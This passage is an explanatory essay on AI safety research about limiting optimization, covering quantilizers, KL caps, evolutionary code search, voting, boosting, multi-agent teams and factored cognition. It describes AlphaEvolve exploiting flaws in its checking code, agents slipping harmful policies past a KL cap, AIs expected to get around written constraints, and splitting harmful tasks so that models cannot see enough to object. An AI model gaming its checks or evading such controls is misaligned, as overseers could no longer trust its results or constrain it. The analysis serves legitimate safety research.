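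Other rules can be better than quantilizing when the risks are different. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, considered a case where an action can turn out at most a fixed amount worse than it looks, but may turn out much better. Every strategy can then fall short of its estimate by the same maximum amount, so the agent might as well take the action with the best estimate. Quantilizing is worthwhile when actions can be far worse than they look and are seldom much better.

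### Why the guarantee wears out

Suppose a quantilizer chooses every step in a chain of T steps. Each step can multiply the probability of a harm by up to 1/q, so a harm with baseline probability p has a probability of at most p/q^T. With q = 0.1, one step makes a harm at most ten times as likely, but ten steps can make it up to ten billion times as likely. The bound would then allow a harm with a baseline probability of one in ten billion to become certain.

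How close a chain gets to this limit depends on the harm. Some harms happen in a single step, such as an assistant accidentally deleting the laboratory's data. If the probability of this is one in a million at each step, it is about 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps without quantilizing. Quantilizing each step with q = 0.1 raises it to at most 1 in 1,000, the same factor of ten as for a single step, provided that earlier choices don't make later accidents more likely.

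Other harms build up over many steps. Suppose that, at every step, the fastest tenth of the available changes are exactly the ones that take a little more access to the laboratory's servers. If an assistant proposes changes without selecting for speed, the chance that ten in a row all take more access is one in ten billion. If a quantilizer picks each change from the fastest tenth, all ten are certain to do so, even though the assistant would propose a change like each of them about once in every ten attempts. Caps on single steps protect well against accidents but badly against outcomes that need many steps in the same direction, such as the +154 project.

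A reader of Gillen's post made this objection, writing that policies "made of individually likely actions may be unlikely in aggregate". The natural remedy is for the laboratory to quantilize over complete projects, so that no project becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. The laboratory can still work one step at a time if it samples each step from the distribution implied by the quantilized projects, given the steps so far. But it must then estimate at every step how likely the project is to finish in the top fraction. Gillen conceded in reply that splitting a quantilized plan exactly into steps might be hard. He hoped that approximate splits would keep roughly the same q, but said he had not yet worked on the question.

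Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, solved a version of the problem for an idealized world. A finite Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with a fixed list of situations, in which the effects of an action depend only on the current situation. Kosoy treated the unknown harm as a penalty in the agent's reward that the designers cannot see. Penalties add up over time, so the worst case depends on how much more often than the baseline the agent reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. A policy that takes ten harmless steps into a situation the baseline almost never reaches would rightly score badly by this measure.

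Her results also make the cap look practical to compute. The agent can choose its action from the current situation alone, and if it discounts the future at a constant rate, its rule need not change over time. She also gave a polynomial-time algorithm, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The main limitation is that someone has to write down the situations and their probabilities beforehand, which no research laboratory can do for its own work.

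### What a cap on the whole chain costs

The 100-step project shows how much a cap reduces usefulness. The middle column below gives the largest factor by which each rule can raise the probability of a harm.

| Rule | Largest factor | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick from the top tenth at every step | 10¹⁰⁰ | +176 |
| Pick from the top tenth of whole projects | 10 | +18 |
| Drop only the worst 2.3% of options at every step | 10 | +6 |

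A cap on the whole chain removes about nine-tenths of the gain. If the laboratory instead gets the same guarantee from separate caps on the steps, it can discard only the very worst options at each step, and it loses two-thirds of the remaining gain. A small allowance of selection is best applied to whole projects.

Loosening the cap doesn't solve the laboratory's problem. To make +154 a likely result, the cap would have to allow a factor of about 10⁵³, and a guarantee that any harm becomes at most 10⁵³ times as likely is useless. *Mild optimization* raises the same problem more generally: if good long-run outcomes are very improbable under the status quo, a quantilizer will probably fall short of them. Curing a disease is improbable in this sense, and so are most of the results people want from AI research.

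A better reply is to improve the baseline. Suppose the laboratory gets more capable assistants, whose average step adds 1 instead of 0. An unselected project then reaches +100, and picking from the top tenth of whole projects gives +118, while still making any project at most ten times as likely as it would be without selection. The ability now comes mostly from the assistants. This seems to be the most promising way to make capped systems useful, but the guarantee is then only as good as the assistants' ordinary behaviour.

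Gillen suggested setting the cap according to how reliable the proxy is. In simplified form, suppose tests on ordinary plans show that the proxy's average error is at most B. The average error on plans that a quantilizer picks is then at most B/q. If B is 0.001 and the laboratory can tolerate an average error of 0.1, it can set q at 0.01. Two steps with q = 0.1 each already reach this limit, so a long chain needs either a proxy with a tiny error or almost no selection at each step.

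Another reader worried that people would always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly more, since each increase does little damage until one goes too far. Gillen agreed, though he thought people would be less tempted to change a q that came from theory. A chain makes the temptation worse, because adding steps loosens the cap on the whole chain without anyone changing q.

### Staying close to a trusted person

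A cap needs a baseline, and the obvious choice is the behaviour of someone trustworthy. Developers already do something similar when they train language models with reinforcement learning, by penalizing the model's KL divergence from an earlier version that only predicts text. The divergences of successive steps add up, so a limit on the total for a whole conversation caps the chain. Picking the best of ten options at each of 100 steps adds up to about 140 nats. A limit of 20 nats lets an agent always do something that the baseline would do about once in 500 million attempts.

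*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, 2024) describes a deeper problem. In practice, the baseline is a model that predicts the trusted person, since the person can't supply probabilities for every possible action. A careful predictor is uncertain about what the person would do in a situation unlike any in its data. It therefore gives some probability to every simple pattern of behaviour, including patterns the person would never follow, and this probability depends on how simple the pattern is rather than how harmful. Once something unprecedented has happened, an agent can adopt a simple harmful policy that diverges only slightly from the predictor, so it stays within the cap while doing things the person would never do.

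Long chains make this worse, because a process that keeps moving in one direction will eventually reach situations the predictor has not seen. Cohen and his co-authors proved their result for an idealized predictor and a very capable agent. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and took the results as evidence that the problem could matter in practice, though they said current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

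Their proposed replacement is a more cautious predictor. It gives weight to an action only if the action is likely under all of its leading models of the person, and it asks the person for help when the models' predictions differ. This would close the loophole, but the predictor would often ask for help in unfamiliar situations, which is where research happens.

### Gillen's later views

Gillen offered his capped optimizer as a tool for alignment research in a January 2023 post. He now states on his profile page that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 does not represent his current views about how difficult alignment is. The bound is a theorem and does not depend on those views, but his later work suggests he is less optimistic about what a capped system could do.

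In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024), Barnett and Gillen argue that large-scale new science is easy to describe by its outcome but hard to describe in any other way. Nobody can list the obstacles in advance, so an AI that succeeds must work out how to get past them as they come up. It will therefore behave as if it is pursuing the outcome. They do not rule out constraining such an AI, but they expect it to find ways around constraints that are easy to write down.

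If that is right, a system with a cap tight enough to be safe may be unable to do the work its owners built it for. The argument is about a single AI and does not directly apply to a thousand assistants and a script. But the arithmetic of the chain supports a similar conclusion, because a result that ordinary work almost never reaches requires either a lot of selection or much better ordinary work.

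Gillen, too, is still looking for ways to limit optimization. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (Gillen, 2025) proposes describing a goal in several overlapping ways and holding some of the descriptions back. The AI makes a plan using the rest, checks it against the held-back descriptions, and shuts down if the plan fails. The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers test a model on data not used in its training.

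One reader objected that nobody can draw a principled line between a loophole and a clever, unexpected solution, so a check that blocks loopholes will block good ideas too. Gillen replied that a plan is a loophole if it exploits a gap between the stated goal and the real one, and that a check containing only things people actually want will not penalize clever solutions. His reply works if designers can keep the check free of their guesses about what a solution should look like. He accepted that some of his examples came close to including such guesses.

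For a chain of steps, how much a passed check tells the laboratory depends on how often the laboratory uses the check. If the laboratory uses it once, at the end, a pass is good evidence that the project is sound. If the laboratory revises the goal after every failure until something passes, the check becomes another selector, as Gillen warned. A check that wrongly passes 5% of bad projects will pass at least one of 20 independent bad attempts about 64% of the time.

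In the discussion of that post, Gillen also said that current language models "kinda quantilize by default", since they tend towards normal behaviour. He doubted that this would still hold for a genuinely creative system. Even if it does hold for each request, a search program can link many such requests into a long chain.

### Programs that improve one version at a time

The clearest early demonstration of such a chain was FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023. Its users wrote a program with one function left open and a way to score the result. The system showed a language model two earlier versions of the function, with the better one last, and asked for a new one. An evaluator ran each new version, discarded those that failed or took too long, and stored the rest with their scores. Higher-scoring versions were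 more likely to appear in later requests. The researchers did not train the model on the problem, and the model carried no plan from one request to the next.

Researchers applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest collection of points on a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known collection had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512. The search took on the order of a million requests to a language model, most of which produced nothing useful.

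A million draws in one round can give at most 20 bits of selection. Splitting the same million into 100 successive rounds of 10,000 could in principle give over 1,300. FunSearch surely achieved far less, because the gains from successive improvements to a program don't simply add. Its designers expected the search to get stuck, so they ran several separate populations in parallel and regularly replaced the worst half of them with copies of good programs from the others.

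AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses stronger models and works on whole programs. The models propose edits, and the evaluator runs the edited program and returns one or more scores. The system's best-known discovery is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

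The team also tested what the chain itself contributes by running a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the models the same initial program every time, so that nothing built on earlier successes. This version did clearly worse than the full system on both kinds of problem in the comparison, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. The test is close to a direct comparison of best-of-n selection and selection along a chain, with the same models proposing the changes.

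AlphaEvolve needed thousands of requests where FunSearch needed millions, and later systems such as ShinkaEvolve and AgenticEvolve need even fewer. Compared with FunSearch, these systems rely more on the parts and less on the selector. In the 100-step project, this is like raising the average contribution of each step, so that a good result takes less selection.

In these searches, the evaluator's criterion determines where the chain goes, and writing the check takes care even in mathematics. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and published the results in November 2025. They found it very good at exploiting weaknesses in their checking code, for example by submitting degenerate solutions or using up a tolerance meant only for rounding errors. The mathematicians could see that such answers missed the point of the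 problem and write a stricter check. A laboratory that scores the quality of research would find such exploits much harder to notice.

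## How much ability weak parts can produce together

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve used language models that could already write decent programs, so some of their success came from the ability of their parts. Two older mathematical results show how to combine much weaker parts, each only slightly better than a coin toss, into a whole that is almost always right. Both results depend on conditions that real AI systems meet only some of the time.

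### A vote among 101 weak judges

Suppose 101 assistants answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and the laboratory goes with the majority. On average 60.6 assistants are right, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 98% of the time. With 11 assistants the figure is 75%, and with 1,001 the majority is wrong less than once in a billion questions. The French mathematician Condorcet published the theorem behind these numbers in 1785, with juries in mind.

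The theorem also shows that voting can reduce accuracy. If each assistant is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 assistants is right about 2% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose the 60% is an average over two kinds of question. Each assistant is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the other third, where a misconception is common. The majority of 101 assistants will then be right on nearly all of the first kind and wrong on nearly all of the second, which comes to about 67% overall. Adding another thousand assistants would not improve this. By the usual formula for correlated samples, the 101 assistants are equivalent to about three independent ones.

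Copies of one language model are likely to share misconceptions in this way. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes estimating two numbers, c and β, from a small pilot run to predict how many of N agents contribute independent evidence. That number levels off as N grows if β is near zero, but keeps rising if β is positive.

A vote returns only answers that many voters gave. If one assistant in a thousand has the idea that solves a research problem, the other 999 outvote that assistant, whereas best-of-n selection with a good test would pick its answer. So voting makes a system more reliable at what its parts can usually do, but it seldom finds answers they rarely think of.

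### Boosting

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a method that always finds a rule slightly better than guessing could be converted into one that finds a rule that is almost always right. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. The technique is called boosting, and its best-known version is AdaBoost, which Schapire developed with Yoav Freund a few years later.

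AdaBoost can build a spam filter by combining weak rules learned from messages that people have already labelled. It starts by giving every message the same weight. A simple learning program then finds a weak rule, perhaps "spam if it contains the word *free*", that is right on 60% of the messages by weight. AdaBoost raises the weight of every message the rule got wrong by a factor of 1.5 relative to those it got right. With the new weights, the same rule is right exactly half the time, so the learning program has to find a different rule to do better than chance. After many rounds, all the rules vote, and the more accurate ones get more votes.

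If every rule beats 50% by at least γ, the share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong after T rounds is at most

exp(−2γ²T).

If each rule is right 60% of the time, γ is 0.1 and the error falls below 1% after about 230 rounds. After about 350 rounds, it falls below 0.1%, so the vote makes no mistakes on a set of 1,000 examples.

To prove this, suppose the weights start with a total of 1 and AdaBoost skips the rescaling that keeps them adding up to 1. Each round with a 60% rule then multiplies the total by 2√(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.98. A message that the final vote gets wrong must end with at least its starting weight, because the rules that got it wrong had at least as many votes as the rules that got it right. So the share of messages that the vote gets wrong can't exceed the remaining total, which is about 0.01 after 230 such rounds.

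Unlike the jury theorem, boosting does not need independent errors, because reweighting forces each new rule to differ from the last one. But the learning program must find an edge on every reweighted set of examples, including sets that consist mostly of the cases earlier rules found hardest. This is a strong requirement. By a standard theorem of game theory, it is equivalent to assuming that some weighted vote among the available rules gets every example right. Boosting finds that vote if it exists. If it doesn't, the edge shrinks towards zero and the error stops falling.

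The procedure also needs correct labels. When a message has the wrong label, a sensible rule's disagreement with that label counts as a miss, and the message gains weight. After ten such misses it weighs about 58 times as much as a message that all ten rules got right. The procedure then favours later rules that reproduce the labeller's mistake.

In AdaBoost, the reweighting procedure directs the optimization. Each weak rule is a crude test that would be harmless and nearly useless by itself. The learning program receives a weighted list of examples and looks for a rule that does slightly better than chance on it, with no record of the combined rule's accuracy. If someone swapped all the labels, the same program with the same pool of rules would produce an equally accurate filter that discards ordinary mail and keeps spam. A laboratory could imitate boosting by sending each new assistant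 the cases that earlier assistants got wrong, but it would need cases with known answers, which are easy to get for spam and hard to get for open research questions.

### A million moves without an error

Voting is especially valuable in long jobs, because even a low error rate can ruin them. If a worker gets each step right 999 times in 1,000, its chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake is about 1 in 10⁴³⁵.

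Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, studied this problem using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks, and then their success rate dropped to zero. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

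Each move went to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. The call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returned one move and the new position, which a program passed on to the next call. Several calls voted on every move, and the first answer to get three votes ahead of any other won. The system also threw out any response that was very long or broke the required format, on the theory that such responses are more likely to contain mistakes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

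If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on one alternative, the right move wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the lead that an answer needs to win. With p = 0.999, a lead of two gives a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion moves would need a lead of four.

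This depends on small steps. When a call returns many moves, two answers count as the same vote only if every move matches. At a 1% error rate per move, the paper's cost formula implies that asking for 100 moves per call about doubles the total cost, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by more than 10,000.

The errors were not perfectly independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when the system tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One move took 18 rounds of voting. If GPT-4.1 mini had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on even one of the million moves, voting would probably have selected that wrong answer.

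As Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, the main limitation is that every call received the strategy. They distinguish *insight* (finding a way to solve a problem) from *execution* (carrying it out), and they tested only execution. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle. In preliminary experiments, agents also voted on how to split a multiplication of large numbers. These experiments went well, but multiplication also has a known method.

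Reliability alone does not make a system a strong optimizer. With a chain of single calls as the baseline and "no errors" as the top rank, the run scores about 1,500 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. That is a huge number, but every move was the one the model was most likely to make anyway. The system does poorly on Flint's test of blocked routes. If someone moved a disk by hand halfway through, the strategy would probably never reach the goal, because it assumes the standard starting position.

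Meyerson and colleagues suggest that splitting a task this finely could be safer than building ever more capable models. Each call has a narrow task and a limited view, so people can audit and restrict it, and the small models involved are less capable of scheming. These are real advantages for a single call, but a call that sees only the position of some disks can't judge what the million moves are for. If someone split a harmful procedure just as finely, they would get the same reliability, and models that might have objected to the whole plan wouldn't see enough of it to object.

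### Ten minutes each

The puzzle was unusually well suited to small steps because its entire state fits in a line of text. Ought, a research nonprofit, had tested a case with a messier state between September and November 2018, when it had people solve programming problems in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an idea and working code. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed a shared document of notes and a code editor to the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work.

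In Ought's programming relay, 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four, working for 48 hours in total. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem, while Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. The comparison is loose because some problems got far more attention than others, and only 25 had chains of more than five people. The players were also new to the format, and Ought did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone. It tentatively concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

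The handovers used up much of the time. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and, in a few cases, needing the full ten minutes just to read it. On one problem, a chain of 41 people made substantial progress but never found a one-line bug, because nobody could understand the code well enough in ten minutes. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer off by about one part in a hundred million, which the website counts as wrong.

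Some relays went well. On one problem, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. Players began to mark which notes were worth reading. The player who had complained about the ten-page document made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that could be done without understanding the larger problem. But whoever defined the job had to understand that problem, and ten minutes was seldom enough for that.

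### Teams of AI agents against single agents

Researchers have since often compared single AI agents with teams of agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the results as mixed and highly dependent on the task. Many of the comparisons are hard to interpret because the team gets more computing power than the single agent, or different instructions.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed much of this problem by giving both sides the same tools and instructions and an equal budget of working steps. They tried nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The teams had up to four agents, and came in four designs: agents working separately, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents debating with one another, and a mixture of coordination and debate. These are the average success rates on five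 of the sets:

| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, agents working separately did about as well as one agent (35% against 34%), and a team with a coordinator did worse (28%). Averaged over all the tasks and designs, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

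Judging from the logs, the results seem to differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide among agents than others. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator can combine what they find. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team split those three actions among agents that mostly repeated one another's checks, and it used its budget on messages.

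Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, which is plausible because a strong agent leaves less to gain. But office tasks had the highest single-agent score and still showed a small gain under one design. With only six sets of tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high starting score from that of a task that doesn't split well. Their full statistical model explained 37% of the variation in performance on data it had not seen. It was better at ranking designs than at predicting their performance, and picked the best design for 87% of new configurations.

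The design in which agents worked separately bears directly on the jury theorem because it had workers but no selector. A final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. This design succeeded 37% of the time on average, against 47% for a single agent. By one measure in the paper, it amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. These error figures come from an analysis of the agents' logs and exaggerate the practical difference. Measured by failed tasks, errors increased by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, and error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other factors.

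Later studies have not found that larger teams always do better. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tested teams of one, three, five and seven agents with a shared memory on 16 research tasks. Larger teams generally did better, but with one model a team of three beat a team of five, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 a team of five overtook a team of seven after about five tasks. For agents that deal directly with users, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that anyone who proposes a team must show that it helps.

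These experiments measure a team's efficiency more than its maximum ability. With equal budgets, a team can outperform a single agent only by using the same effort better. A laboratory with a thousand assistants has far more effort available than one agent could use in the same time, so it may achieve more even if it wastes most of that effort. The experiments also involved at most a handful of agents, and the strongest models that Kim and colleagues tested are now more than a year old. They are good evidence that splitting up a task reduces efficiency, but weak evidence about what very large systems can do.

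### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, thought anyone who had worked at a company could have predicted the relay result. In 2022 he published a deliberately one-sided attack on problem factorization, the strategy of dividing a hard problem into pieces small enough for workers with little time or context. He mainly criticized HCH, an idealized tree in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, and called it an infinite bureaucracy.

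Defenders of HCH often say that its workers, unlike real bureaucrats, would all be trying to help. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and their organizations still work badly. He thinks the organizations lack coordination and good interfaces, meaning ways to divide a problem so that each side can work without understanding the other. For example, a business owner knows what the business wants from a contract and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects the two together to write a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert. People have had centuries and strong financial reasons to solve that problem.

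He accepts that some problems divide well, and gives assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But a plan that relies on factorization for all its hard work must be able to divide every subproblem it meets, so one indivisible subproblem is enough to stop it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, replied that economists' explanations of why organizations are inefficient nearly always assume that people have different interests. Copies of one person would have the same interests, he argued, and would be cheap enough that an organization could add as many coordinators as it liked. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of around 20 people where everyone seemed to want the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

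Another participant in the discussion supported Wentworth with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to be honest, yet they spent hours every week negotiating over who could do what. They then dropped the rules and let anyone do as they liked, provided they paid the house for the infection risk they brought home, and most of the negotiating stopped. Negotiating had been hard because nobody knew how much an activity was worth to someone else, and they could not learn this just from having shared goals. The example also gives some support to optimists, because a better procedure solved the problem without anyone becoming smarter.

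The best reply, from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was similar. An organization of people has to teach its procedures to every new employee. An organization made of copies of one model can develop an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, so it can use far more sophisticated procedures than any human office does. Wentworth accepted this, but added that if procedures are going to make the difference, proposals should cover them in much more detail and researchers should be testing them on people now. The million-step experiment, published three years later, supports Shah on execution, because a careful procedure made identical cheap workers far more reliable than one worker. It does not answer Wentworth's point about finding a good way to divide the problem, since the researchers supplied the division.

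Shah had also predicted the relay result. Before anyone played, he guessed that ten-minute turns would make one of the harder problems take more than 50 times as long, and he later said he would have been more hopeful about 30-minute turns. The length of a turn may matter a great deal, because reading the notes takes the same time however long the turn is. If it takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for work and a 30-minute turn leaves 22, so tripling the turn gives eleven times as much working time.

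The argument from numbers is weaker. Shah pointed out that if each worker can ask two subquestions, and developers repeatedly train a new model to imitate the whole group, 100 repetitions would approximate an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) workers. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that someone could defend almost any plan by hoping the trend reverses at some enormous size. He seems right to want a reason beyond sheer numbers. Numbers help when the work divides cleanly or when many workers can each make an independent attempt. Identical copies are well suited to divided work because they are easy to coordinate, but they are badly suited to independent attempts because they share the same blind spots.

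In principle, a large enough organization of weak parts can compute anything a computer can. Wentworth himself pointed out that if every person in the tree acted as a transistor, together they could run any program, including a very capable AI. He called this useless for alignment, because the people's good sense would play no part in what the program did.

His objection applies only to dividing a problem into parts, and a system can solve hard problems without doing that. AlphaEvolve improved whole programs, so nobody had to work out in advance which pieces the solution would need. A laboratory that tried and failed to split its research among a thousand assistants could still give them all the same problem, score their answers and build on the best one. The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that small, understandable subtasks will make a system capable, but almost no reason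 to doubt that a selector could.

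## Splitting a question into a tree of small questions

AI safety researchers use the term factored cognition for solving a problem by splitting it into small questions that different workers answer separately. Its proponents usually hope to gain ability without generating many candidates and selecting the one with the highest score. They want each worker to answer a small question with ordinary good sense, and the answers to combine into something no worker could have produced alone.

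Ought, the nonprofit behind the programming relay, made factored cognition its main project in 2018. In its design, each question gets its own workspace, where one person works on it for a short time, such as 15 minutes. That person can open documents that the question links to, ask sub-questions, and reply. Each sub-question goes to a new person in a new workspace, who sees only what the question contains or links to. Ought kept the time short because in a long job, much of the reasoning builds up in someone's head, where nobody can check it. People with so little time must write down whatever the next person needs. Ought wanted to train AI systems on these written steps, so that a bad outcome could happen only through a series of steps that people had endorsed.

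### One question and 26 workers

Suppose the laboratory has rewritten the code that loads its training data and wants to know whether training got faster. It has logs from two runs, one with the old code and one with the new. Each log has 100 lines, each giving the time one training step took. The laboratory sends the question, with links to both logs, to the root, which is the worker at the top of a tree.

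| Worker | Question received | Workers consulted | Answer passed up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Did the new code make training faster? | The three workers below | The logs are no evidence that it did |
| Old-code worker | What was the average time per step with the old code? | Ten, who each add up ten lines | 0.50 seconds |
| New-code worker | What was the average time per step with the new code? | Ten, who each add up ten lines | 0.45 seconds |
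| Differences worker | Did anything else differ between the two runs? | Two, who compare the settings and the machines | The new code ran on a newer machine, which needs about 10% less time for the same work |

The workers build the answer from the bottom up. Twenty of them add ten numbers each and pass up their sums. The old-code worker adds its ten sums, gets 50 seconds, divides by 100 steps and reports 0.50 seconds per step. The new-code worker does the same and reports 0.45. The root now has three short answers, from which it concludes that the time per step fell by 10%, that the newer machine would explain the whole fall, and that the logs therefore don't show that the code helped.

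Each worker sees very little. Those that add ten numbers have no information about the comparison between the two runs, and the root never reads either log. The result is sound only because the root asked what else had differed. Otherwise, the laboratory would have attributed the machine's speed to the new code, even though the other 23 workers had done their jobs perfectly.

This tree has no tendency towards a particular answer. It would return a slowdown as readily as a speed-up, and no worker collects alternatives and keeps the one that scores best. If every tree worked like this, factored cognition would optimize only mildly.

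### Hugh and his copies

HCH, the ideal that Wentworth criticized, extends this procedure without limit. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first published in 2016. In his definition, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought it was the best way so far to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

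The definition allows Hugh to pass his question on unchanged, but then every copy does the same and nobody answers it. Each Hugh therefore has to ask easier questions than the one he received. One reader gave the example of a mathematical proof. Hugh can't prove a conjecture, but he sees that he could with the help of three smaller results, A, B and C, so he asks about each of them. The Hugh who receives A may need three smaller results of his own. Eventually some Hugh gets a statement he can prove directly and passes the proof back up, and each Hugh above him builds his own proof from the ones he receives. A Hugh who gets stuck can report that.

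If the questions don't get easier, the definition may not pick out a single answer. Another reader imagined a message so persuasive that whoever reads it passes it on. A machine that returned this message to every question would satisfy the definition, because each Hugh would give that answer after consulting the machine. The answer would be worthless even though every Hugh is the same decent person. Christiano agreed that such cases have a whole class of solutions and that ruling out the bad ones would take work.

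Trees grow very quickly. If each worker asks ten sub-questions and the tree has six levels below the root, it contains

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111

workers, nine-tenths of them at the bottom. At 15 minutes each, they do about 278,000 hours of work, which would take one person nearly 140 years of full-time employment. If everyone on a level works at the same time, the root has its answer in under two hours, and it has to read only ten replies.

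A reader asked Christiano to imagine a tree with ten levels, in which each person works for one day and can ask ten questions, and to name the hardest problem it could solve. That tree would employ about 1.1 billion people. Christiano guessed that it could start with no calculus and get to general relativity, at least if people could pass one another links to longer documents, but he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at each level would do all day. That is the right question, because a billion separate days of work can combine to solve a hard problem only if each person can get started from a short message.

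Christiano hoped to approximate such a tree through the repeated rounds of training that Shah's argument from numbers assumes. He did not expect anyone to run the tree in full.

### A search with no searcher

The same kind of tree can do something quite unlike the comparison of two logs. Suppose the laboratory's training code has six options with ten possible values each, which makes a million combinations. The laboratory asks the root which combination trains fastest, and every worker follows this rule:

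- If the question fixes all six options, run the test and report the time.
- Otherwise, ask ten workers the same question with one more option fixed, a different value for each worker, and pass up the fastest result.

The bottom level has a million workers, so together they test every combination, and the root reports the fastest. This is best-of-n selection with n = 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Each worker chooses among at most ten results, which is about 3.3 bits, but the winning combination was selected six times, once at each level above the bottom, and 6 × 3.3 is about 20.

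A chain that set the options one at a time would need only 60 tests, but it could get stuck where the options interfere with one another. The tree avoids this by comparing only complete combinations, which takes a million tests. As an ideal, HCH sets no limit on the number of Hughs, so it includes exhaustive searches of any size.

Exhaustive search also finds any combination that exploits a flaw in the score, such as one that produces a fast time by skipping part of the training. The worker who reports that combination has only followed the rule. The same tree could search plans or messages if each level fixed the next step or the next word.

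A tree can run programs other than search, since its workers can act as Wentworth's transistors or, in Ought's version, as the interpreter of a programming language. Ought concluded that whenever a tree fails to solve a problem, it is because the workers failed to come up with the right program through short tasks, since the tree could have run it.

That makes the choice of sub-questions the hard part. The proof that there are infinitely many primes is short once someone asks whether, given any finite list of primes, it is always possible to construct one that is missing. Someone who doesn't already know the proof may never think to ask this. If only one of 10,000 plausible ways to split a research problem works, a worker who tries 100 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

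More workers can help with this too. In Ought's design, a worker can first ask which approach to take to a problem, then ask another worker to carry out the suggested approach. Ought considered this in some ways its most important example, because a tree that relies on its workers to see a good split directly won't get far beyond what they already know. But if many workers propose approaches and others keep the most promising, the tree contains a selector after all.

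### Telling the workers not to search

Some defenders of HCH exclude brute-force search (trying every possibility) from the ideal. One reason is that Christiano's plan needs a trained model that reproduces the tree's answers with far less computation than the tree would use. A model might learn to shortcut a long line of sensible reasoning, but it has no shortcut to the result of trying 10⁶⁰ possibilities one after another, so training can't approach an ideal that depends on such a search.

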